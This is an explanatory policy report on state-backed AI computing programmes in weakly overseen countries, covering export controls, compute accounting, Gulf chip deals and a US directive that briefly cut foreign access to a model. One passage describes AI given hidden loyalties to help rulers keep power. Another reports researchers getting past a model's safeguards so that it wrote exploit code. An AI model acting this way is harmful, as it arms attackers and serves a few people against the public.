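# National AI computing programmes in countries with weak oversight: the risks and the proposed controls

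## National AI computing programmes and what "weaker oversight" means

National AI computing programmes are government efforts to build or buy the data centres and specialised chips that artificial intelligence runs on. They are the largest part of sovereign AI, meaning state-backed work to bring AI computing, models or data under national control. Democracies run such programmes, as do monarchies and one-party states where courts, legislatures and newspapers have little say over how the government uses its computing power.

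Critics worry that a government with no domestic accountability could use a large supply of computing power against its own population, or let companies and armies barred by American export rules use it. A growing number of data centres with little supervision might also make international rules on AI harder to agree and enforce. Other analysts think the danger is exaggerated, or that withholding chips would do more harm than good. The two most discussed controls are export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips, and compute accounting, which means recording which chips exist, where they are and what work they did, and checking that the totals agree.

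### Why governments want their own AI

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public index of projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, counts a project only if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts material public investment into domestic computing, models or data. The index's method note, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), also requires a documented instrument (a law, a contract or a memorandum) and a contribution in money or in kind, so a minister's endorsement or a press release about a "strategic partnership" does not qualify on its own. For data centres, the machines must also be in the country or its region.

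Other definitions of AI sovereignty are looser. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the World Economic Forum stresses reduced reliance on foreign technology, while IBM applies the idea to companies as well as states. Almost no one uses the term to mean self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of ways to make independent decisions about AI. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that no country is self-sufficient, because American firms design most of the advanced chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

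Governments usually have several motives for these programmes. For security, ministries want to keep sensitive data at home and have assured access to AI for defence and intelligence. Deloitte, the consulting firm helping to set up Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, has spoken of keeping sensitive official data in the emirate. Governments also hope for investment, jobs and higher productivity, and they want models that work in their own languages, since those trained mostly on English text can serve Korean or Hindi speakers badly. Finally, they want autonomy. CNAS (2026) attributed much of the enthusiasm to unease about the United States, with governments hedging against the chance that Washington will change its rules, cut off access or use their dependence as leverage.

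Suppliers encourage national AI computing programmes. In *Sovereign AI in 2025*, Dale (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, criticised Britain for lacking its own AI infrastructure. Dale calls the criticism somewhat self-serving, because Britain would fill that infrastructure largely with Nvidia's chips.

### Chips, operations and the TPP measure

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and argues that compute is the easiest to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count, and very few firms can make them.

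Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and engineers link thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. Developers use clusters to train models and to run them. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large body of data. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to search camera footage, is called inference, and an owner with enough chips can run many copies at once. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its files for anyone to download, run and alter. A government that uses one can skip most of the training.

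The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A.X K1, a South Korean national model, is a useful example because its developers published the details. It uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so the run took roughly 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10^24, operations. According to CNAS, the run used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days.

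American export rules need a number for the chip instead of the run, and they use total processing performance, or TPP. The calculation takes the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers it works on, that is, how many binary digits each number occupies. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

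989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, so a manufacturer can't change the score by quoting a different kind of arithmetic. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, and the score barely changes. TPP measures only the speed of one chip, so a licensing officer still has to ask how many chips the buyer will own and who will use them.

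### How much countries are building

Most of the world's AI compute lies outside these programmes. CNAS estimates that 90 per cent of the computing power needed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is in the United States and China. The figure is based on data from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2025 found about three-quarters of GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some Chinese systems. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese production, is that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That would leave 18 per cent for the rest of the world instead of 10, but the difference does not show that its share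 has grown, because the first method counts clusters that researchers could identify and the second counts chips that crossed borders.

Activity in that remainder is growing quickly. The CNAS index, which excludes the United States and China, lists 185 projects. Of these, 59 per cent include data centres, supercomputers or other infrastructure, 32 per cent include models and 9 per cent include datasets. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. CNAS's companion analysis, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), finds projects in 67 countries, 40 per cent of which back only one. Ten countries, most of them lower- or middle-income, entered the index for the first time in the first half of 2026. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties around the world, rates two of the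 ten as Free (Ghana and Uruguay), two as Not Free (Cambodia and Egypt) and the other six as Partly Free.

Investment is far more geographically concentrated than projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. The regional share includes money going to accountable governments. Freedom House gives Japan 96 points out of 100, Taiwan 93 and South Korea 83.

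These totals also include money that has not been spent. CNAS adds together announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and past spending, because the underlying documents often fail to distinguish them. A government that announces a ten-year goal in one speech can therefore rank above one that publishes a modest budget every year and spends it. Even the money that governments do spend is small compared with commercial investment. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026 alone.

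The programmes still depend on American suppliers. Nvidia provides chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A ministry that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud providers still depends on American chip designers. This dependence is the main source of leverage for anyone who wants to set conditions on the programmes.

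### Two meanings of weak oversight

People who call a country's oversight of AI weak may have either of two quite different failings in mind.

Domestic oversight is the ability of courts, a legislature, the press and regulators to check how a government uses AI on people. The UAE is an example of a country without it. According to Freedom House (2025), political parties are illegal, the only elections are limited ones for members of an advisory body, and seven hereditary rulers hold ultimate executive, legislative and judicial power. Nobody outside that group can force the state to explain or stop a surveillance system.

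Export enforcement is a country's ability and will to keep controlled chips, or time on them, from barred users. The usual failure is diversion, in which exported chips reach a person or country not allowed to have them. With remote access, the foreign customer rents computing time over the internet and never receives a chip. It therefore helps to distinguish a data centre's host country from its users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* makes the same point about its map of the world's clusters, many of which serve customers through the cloud.

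The two failings need not go together. Freedom House scores Malaysia at 53 and the UAE at 18, so Malaysia's government faces much more restraint at home. Yet Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. Mismatched customs records are only suggestive, but the example is enough to show that domestic restraints on a government do not by themselves prevent smuggling.

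The opposite combination is just as possible, and Abu Dhabi's government cloud suggests how it could arise. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement owns the project and the American company Oracle operates it. An American operator is well placed to notice if racks of chips leave the building. It is much less obvious that the operator could object to what a government department does, lawfully under local law, with its own account. (Whether Emirati enforcement really is strong is a question of fact. The lack of independent courts does not settle it either way.)

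The two failings need different remedies. Locks, inspections and chip counts can reduce diversion, but they will not give residents the right to challenge a surveillance order. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence of one failing as proof of the other.

No direct measure of domestic AI oversight covers the world, so Freedom House's scores serve as a proxy. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Freedom House, 2026) covers events of 2025 and awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. A second survey, *Freedom on the Net*, is more relevant because 40 of its 100 points concern violations of users' rights. The UAE earned 5 of those 40 in the 2025 edition. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* report cites long prison sentences for human rights defenders over online content, and surveillance and arrests of ordinary users. However, the survey is losing coverage.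 *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) assesses only 38 countries, after Freedom House paused work on 34 others.

Neither survey is designed to rate control over government AI, and the categories are coarse. India is rated Partly Free and has working courts and contested elections, yet in February 2026 its government introduced rules that cut the time social media platforms have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. The scores are enough to sort countries roughly, but not to determine whether a particular ministry could misuse a particular data centre undetected.

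### Seven programmes compared

The table pairs programmes of very different sizes with the latest ratings from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. Most of the details come from CNAS and Epoch AI. The Brazilian entry comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which mixes private and public announcements, so the Brazilian state's role is uncertain.

| Programme | Size | Chip supplier | Freedom House score, 2026 | Built or announced |
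|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Over 4,000 Blackwell chips; $3.54 billion | Nvidia | 18, Not Free | Operational |
| UAE: Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, within a planned 5-gigawatt campus | Unclear | 18, Not Free | Planned (2025 data) |
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | Up to 500 megawatts; 18,000 chips in the first phase | Nvidia and AMD | 9, Not Free | Planned (2025 data) |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About $1.14 billion, including models and data | Mainly Nvidia and AMD | 62, Partly Free | Partly operational |
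| Brazil: gigawatt-scale site | Around 1 gigawatt or more | Unclear | 73, Free | Announced |
| South Africa: African Compute Initiative | About $4.2 million; some 100 users in the first year | Not disclosed | 81, Free | In development |
| Poland: Helios | 440 GH200 and 24 H100 chips | Nvidia | 82, Free | Operational |

Vietnam (20), Kazakhstan (23) and Thailand (33) also have low ratings, and all three are Not Free. CNAS records that Kazakhstan and Thailand depend on Chinese models. Kazakhstan built its national language model, AlemLLM, with direct technical help from the Chinese firm 01.AI, and a Thai project builds on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. American control over chips gives Washington no leverage over these models.

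The gap between plans and working machines is widest in the Gulf, where both the Emirati and the Saudi campuses also need American permission for their chips. Epoch AI very roughly estimates, from the stated electrical power and completion year, that the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. That stock has been more than tripling every year, so the campus would be a far smaller share of the total by the time it was finished. Abu Dhabi's operating government cloud has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.06 per cent of the world's stock.

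That percentage probably shouldn't be dismissed, because the cloud has roughly eight times the computing power that trained South Korea's national model. If it ran at the same efficiency and was used for nothing else, it could repeat that 73-day training run in nine or ten days.

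## The case for holding compute back where oversight is weak

People who want to limit the supply of AI chips to countries with weak oversight are worried about three harms. Each harm would occur only if every step in a chain of events happened, so this section sets out the steps.

1. Misuse by the host government. A state acquires a large amount of compute for ordinary purposes. Its police, intelligence services or army take a share, and nobody at home can refuse them. They use it to censor, watch or attack people they could not previously reach, whether residents or neighbours.
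2. Leakage to others. Advanced chips arrive in a country that also does business with barred users. Someone there resells the chips, rents out time on them, or fails to protect the AI models stored on site. A foreign army or a blacklisted company gains abilities that export rules exist to deny it.
3. Escape from common rules. A group of countries agrees to restrict some kind of AI work. A host country outside the agreement has enough compute for that work, so developers move it there or the host takes it on itself. The countries inside see that restraint costs them business and buys little safety, and they loosen their rules.

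Human-rights organisations write mostly about misuse, and national-security analysts mostly about leakage. Escape from common rules gets less attention, perhaps because few such rules exist yet.

### Use against residents and neighbours

Compute is easy to redirect. The same data centre can translate tax forms in the morning and search recorded phone calls in the afternoon, without any change to its chips. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among the security risks that countries could divert chips allocated for civilian use to military programmes, or use them to strengthen authoritarian government.

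Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, written by Freedom House researchers who also worked on the 2025 *Freedom on the Net* survey, describes the consequences of these programmes for residents, beginning with censorship. In early 2025 a Thai government science agency released Pathumma, a language model trained to "understand Thai context and culture", and that June it announced funding from an Nvidia subsidiary for more work on Thai models. Thai law restricts a great deal of political speech, above all criticism of the monarchy, and a developer who answers to the Thai government will probably build the same restrictions into the model. Vietnam already requires chatbots, foreign or domestic, to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects.

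The article's best evidence on censorship comes from China. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab that studies the resilience of media, compared the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek with Gemini and ChatGPT. DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than the American ones did, and suppressed more of it. However, a limit on chips would barely hinder this kind of censorship, because retraining an open-weight model to refuse certain questions takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build one.

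Surveillance depends heavily on compute. Police can't use camera footage or phone calls until a person or a machine has gone through them, and the number of streams a state can search automatically depends on how many chips it can run. The Freedom House researchers point to Chinese police who track protests with facial recognition, and to the Emirati government's long record of monitoring human rights defenders. The Emirati record is strong evidence of intent but weaker evidence that surveillance depends on compute, because the government did most of this monitoring before it had large AI data centres.

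Their last concern is disconnection from the global internet. Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan in June 2025 for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", the same justification both governments give for blocking foreign websites. Before its January 2025 election, Belarus blocked every site hosted abroad. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the rest of the world. Less than a year later, the government cut Iranians off during mass protests. A shutdown is costly for the government that orders one, since banks, firms and ministries lose foreign services too, and domestic substitutes would lower that cost. But these three governments are already under heavy sanctions. Withholding American chips from them is existing policy, and it did not stop the plans. (Just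 Security even allows that Iran's offline design may have been a response to sanctions.)

Neighbours also have reasons to worry. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warn in the *Foreign Policy* essay *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that vast data centres could greatly increase the surveillance and cyber capabilities of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They add that both countries have spied on American citizens, and that the Gulf's progress in AI could erode Israel's military advantage. The chips might do harm even if nobody misuses them. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University has suggested that sending hundreds of thousands of chips with possible military uses to Iran's rivals could make a nuclear agreement with Iran harder to reach.

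The risk of misuse justifies withholding chips only if the security services can get access to the machines, a shortage of compute is what limits them now, and the government cannot buy chips elsewhere. A police force that lacks good data, or that already has all the computing power it can use, gains little from more compute.

### Ruling with fewer people

Another argument about misuse is that AI could make rulers less dependent on other people's cooperation. Rulers need soldiers who are willing to fire, clerks to keep the files and engineers to run the network, and any of them can refuse, resign or leak information. In 2025 researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, the few people who control those systems could seize or keep power without persuading many others to go along.

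The Forethought researchers described several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace staff who owe loyalty to the law with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty. A small group could also have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The researchers also described slower routes, in which AI concentrates wealth and makes it harder for the public to understand what is going on.

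Compute determines how many copies of an AI system can work at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so a nation's power will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips are available to run it. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They also think AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

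Losing officials and soldiers who might refuse an order would do the most harm where other institutions are weakest. Someone using a loyal AI workforce to plot against a democracy would still face courts, a legislature, opposition parties and a free press. The UAE lacks such checks, so the possibility of refusal is one of the few restraints left there.

This argument is a forecast, and it needs adapting to apply to a national compute programme. Much of Forethought's concern was with leading AI developers and the governments that oversee them, because exclusive access matters most for the most advanced AI. A government that imports both its chips and its models will usually have worse AI than its suppliers. An established dynasty also doesn't need a coup, so in the Gulf the argument is about keeping power. It depends on AI reliable enough to replace officials and on enough chips to run that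 AI at the scale of a bureaucracy or an army.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Leakage worries many people who have no view on how the Emirati police behave. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Both come from few producers, so officials can follow a shipment from its source. Quantity also matters for both, since more fissile material gives a weapon a larger yield and more compute generally gives a more capable model. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used on a model and its benchmark results. Even rivals may want controls. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country stood to gain if the material went missing.

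Under the proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the machines with the declared inventory. Chips that an owner wrote off as broken would go through supervised disposal to prevent secret resale.

The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium has limits. A bomb-maker has to possess the uranium, but a customer can rent chips on another continent, and a thief can copy a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) without moving any hardware. Chips also need replacing after three to five years, whereas enriched uranium lasts practically for ever. Old chips are therefore less worth tracking, but buyers have to keep returning to suppliers for new ones.

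The proposal has a narrower target than the uranium comparison suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not propose refusing chips to every undemocratic government, and they would like China to guard its own chips in the same way. Their argument supports keeping track of the chips in Abu Dhabi, but not withholding them. They also want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing models, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. If they are right, Chinese intelligence could steal a model from California too, so moving the model to the Gulf adds risk only to the extent that a Gulf site is easier to break into.

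### The objection to building American AI in the Gulf

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says discussion of the deals has focused on the risks that chips will be diverted to China or that Chinese users will reach them remotely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who wrote it while at the Carnegie Endowment, explain why they consider the Emirati and Saudi governments risky partners. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has sold its stakes in some Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment. But its chairman, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, has close ties to Beijing, and the Emirati and Chinese air forces have exercised together in Xinjiang. Saudi Arabia sells more oil to China than to any other country and works with Russia to keep oil prices high.

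They also find it telling that China did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei, since Beijing usually objects when other countries reject its technology. This is weak evidence, because China may have cared more about its other business with the UAE. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* cites more serious reports from 2022 that G42 was passing American chips to China.

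The essay's other arguments would apply even if no chips leaked. AI developers in the United States are short of chips, so each one sold to the Gulf is one they cannot buy. Cheap Gulf energy is a poor reason to build there, because the American problem is mostly slow permits, and Canada, Norway, Finland and Australia have power to spare. Worst of all, according to the essay, the United States would come to depend on the region for computing as it once did for oil. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that Iran, under attack from the United States and Israel, has since bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, a danger the essay did not discuss. A Gulf democracy with excellent courts would run the same risk, so this last argument is about location rather than oversight.

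Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf with local partners, but would keep the largest operations out and hold Emirati companies about a generation behind the best AI. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a companion article, gives numerical benchmarks for this approach. The table compares their benchmarks with two existing programmes. The HUMAIN figure assumes that each chip equals 2.5 H100s, their estimate for Nvidia's GB200.

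| H100-equivalents | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | Abu Dhabi's operating government cloud |
| About 45,000 | The 18,000 chips in the first phase of Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN |
| 320,000 | The most a foreign company with strict security could have bought by 2027 under a Biden-era rule, since rescinded |
| Over 400,000 within two years | Enough to put Gulf companies on course for frontier-scale data centres |
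| Over 1 million by 2027, for one company | Possibly enough for the world's largest training cluster |

They considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, but the deals under discussion were far larger. Phillips-Robins told TIME, in *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*, that they would be bigger than any AI training system then in existence. These benchmarks date from May 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute has grown quickly since, so the same number of chips is now a smaller share of frontier compute.

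The argument about leakage assumes that barred users cannot easily get the same computing power elsewhere, and that a Gulf data centre leaks more than the alternatives would. It also assumes that someone can enforce the limits. The American Security Project notes that BIS, the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025. Those losses could be a reason to approve fewer exports until the office can check on them, or to fund the office.

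### Hosting work that other countries restrict

Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lenient rules, and AI developers could do something similar with training runs if the host country had enough computing power. If a future agreement restricted runs above 10^26 operations, Abu Dhabi's government cloud, at the efficiency of South Korea's national training run, would complete about 2 × 10^23 operations a day and take roughly 500 days to reach the limit. A cluster of 400,000 H100-equivalents would be forty times as large and reach it in under two weeks. Most of today's national programmes are therefore too small to undermine such a rule, but the largest planned campuses would not be. An unnamed American official, quoted in a separate Just Security article on the Gulf deals, said that the most powerful AI training site of 2029 might be in the UAE.

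Several steps in this argument are untested. No international agreement yet limits what developers may train, so nobody knows which countries would stay outside one. A host country's refusal to sign would matter less if an American company ran the site and the US government could hold that company to American rules. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider it unresolved which country has ultimate authority over AI in these data centres, even where American companies own them.

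Withholding chips could also backfire by removing one reason for countries to join a system of international rules. The analyst Tim Fist told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that the United States might supply chips on certain conditions to build a "chips-for-peace-style" system of this kind.

### What each side would ask of a buyer

The human-rights and security arguments both lead to conditions on supply, but the conditions are very different. In its *Policy Recommendations* (2025), Freedom House asks governments that build AI systems to assess the effects on human rights, let affected communities comment, and collect only the data a service needs. It also asks companies that work with those governments to do their own investigations of the risks to rights. In *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) expect such companies to come under pressure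 to violate rights, as telecommunications firms and social media platforms have for the past 15 years.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would require large buyers to cut financial ties with Chinese and Russian entities, meet American cybersecurity standards, report where their chips are, and get permission before transferring any. Chinese customers could still rent the chips for ordinary business, but not to train advanced models or for military or intelligence work. They also suggest wider concessions, such as ending joint exercises with China and supporting American positions at the United Nations. None of the specific conditions they list concerns how a Gulf government treats its residents.

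A state could therefore meet the security conditions by accounting for every chip and keeping Chinese firms out, and still use the machines to track dissidents. The same disagreement affects where to set the chip limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept tens of thousands of chips because that is too few to threaten the American lead, though they acknowledge that it is enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis and for modelling nuclear weapons. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is well below that level, so a cap set there would not address concerns about Emirati surveillance.

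The human-rights conditions are harder to enforce. They rely partly on a government without domestic oversight to assess itself. The supplier is then the main outside check, but American companies see little of what customers do with their chips. Security analysts describe a more credible penalty. Because chips need replacing every few years, the US government can refuse the next licence to a buyer who breaks the terms. In principle, it could also refuse replacements to a government that had used earlier chips against its critics, if it could detect that use.

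## The cases for letting compute spread, on American terms or for national independence

Many people who distrust unaccountable governments still think AI compute should spread. Some want the United States to supply it, so that Washington can withhold chips, cloud services and export licences from a customer who misuses them. Others see this power as the danger, and think a country should own enough of its AI to keep it running when a foreign government objects. The disagreement intensified in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users from one of the world's most capable AI models.

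### Supply on American terms

Supporters of American supply argue that governments will build AI data centres whatever Washington does, and that Chinese companies will supply them if American companies are not allowed to. A government that buys from American companies needs American chips, software and licences for years afterwards, and Washington can use that need to influence it.

The Trump administration adopted this argument as policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Biden administration had relied heavily on restricting chip exports, and CNAS (2025) described the new plan as a shift towards promoting American technology abroad. MeriTalk reported that the White House offered hardware, models, software, applications and technical standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* (PYMNTS) quotes a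 passage describing failure to meet foreign demand as an "unforced error" that would send customers to America's rivals.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the offer to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he spoke of rejecting global governance to pursue real AI sovereignty. He defined this sovereignty, according to ExecutiveGov, as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. He told Fox News that American companies build the infrastructure "and it belongs to the country deploying it".

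The owner would still depend on American companies for replacement chips. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, wrote that Washington was offering partners sovereignty on its own terms while many of them were trying to depend on it less. The London think tank Chatham House similarly complained in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either America or China must serve, with partners tied into dependent systems. Supporters of the policy can accept much of that description, because selling American technology would give Washington no influence if customers could easily do without it.

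In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000, so the sale was small, but in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington values it as a legal precedent for much larger ones. American companies could then serve customers in Asia and Africa from the Gulf. Soliman also wants the department to publish its security requirements, so that other countries know how to qualify and have a reason to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones.

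Soliman counts Gulf data centres towards America's computing capacity in its competition with China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, by contrast, counted every chip sold to the Gulf as one that developers in the United States could not buy. The right count depends on who uses the machines. A site in Abu Dhabi that mostly serves American companies adds to American capacity in a way that a Saudi government cluster does not.

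In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a CSET report on the Gulf deals, Chavez (2025) accepts that some chips or models may leak but thinks leaving the market to China would be worse. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu will not wait while American officials deliberate. Chavez also hopes that rules on transparency and responsible use, built into the infrastructure from the start, could spread democratic values to countries that are not democracies. For people in those countries, this is the most important claim in the case for letting compute spread, but so far little evidence supports it. The requirements the Commerce Department announced for the November 2025 sales concerned security and reporting.

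### Would the customers turn to China?

Chinese competition is most credible in models and cloud services. Huawei's cloud business already supports government users in Saudi Arabia, according to Chatham House, even though HUMAIN buys its chips from Nvidia. Some national programmes also build on Chinese open-weight models, which are free.

Chips are harder to replace, and Chavez's warning about Chinese chips mostly concerns how fast they are improving. The UAE offers a partial test of whether buyers turn to China when American chips are held up, because the chips it expected after President Trump's visit in May 2025 arrived very slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 a year and had received only a first batch by July 2026. Emirati leaders grew frustrated with Washington, but the hedging the article describes was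 towards Europe, where an Abu Dhabi fund put more money into a Paris data centre whose main tenant is the French AI company Mistral. The test is only partial because a customer whose order is late has more reason to wait than one who has been refused outright.

The argument also requires customers to be free to choose China, since otherwise the United States would lose nothing by refusing them, yet dependent enough on America that supplying them brings influence. These conditions are in tension, but both can hold at different times. A government choosing its first supplier has options, but once its engineers have written their software for Nvidia's chips, changing supplier is slow and expensive. Washington therefore gets the most from the relationship if it sets conditions before the first delivery and customers believe it will enforce them later.

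Chavez warns that the United States could also come to depend on the Gulf. Gulf investors help finance American AI companies, which might keep quiet about human rights to protect that funding. A chip designer might put Gulf orders ahead of those from American public bodies. The United States could end up committed to multi-billion-dollar projects that it can no longer credibly supervise.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced chips going to the UAE. Just Security argues that Washington gave up its control over compute and got very little in return. This is a serious objection to the argument that exports give Washington influence, because a government cannot threaten to refuse a licence that the buyer no longer needs.

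### The eighteen-day block on Fable

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

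According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

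The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The order had therefore kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere.

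Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the block (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Foreign politicians focused more on the US government's power to issue the order than on the jailbreak. On 14 June the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and fail to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Two members of the European Parliament were blunter in a statement released the next day,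 *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026). Christophe Grudler of France said that the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was more than willing to use it. Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands said that Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization". By 17 June President Macron was warning that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (DW, 2026).

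The order understandably looked like a kill switch, meaning a government's ability to stop AI services in other countries remotely. It took effect immediately and without warning. It applied by nationality, so a British hospital was in the same legal position as a hostile hacker. It did not exempt close allies, and DW reports that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption.

The US government's motive is less clear. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that the government wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable, and used export law because it was available. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that they were more concerned about powerful models than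 about putting pressure on foreigners. The hospital lost its service either way, but the motive should affect how much a country spends on avoiding a repeat. A supplier that blocks only the models it considers dangerous is a smaller threat to everyday services than one that cuts off those services to win a dispute.

The United States has also cut off everyday services. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order from President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

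The council also says that hosting compute on French soil might help France in negotiations but would not stop Washington from shutting off American services such as Fable, which Anthropic controlled. To be safe from a similar order, a country needs the files of a model good enough for the job as well as machines to run it on. The episode is therefore a better argument for national or open-weight models than for chips alone.

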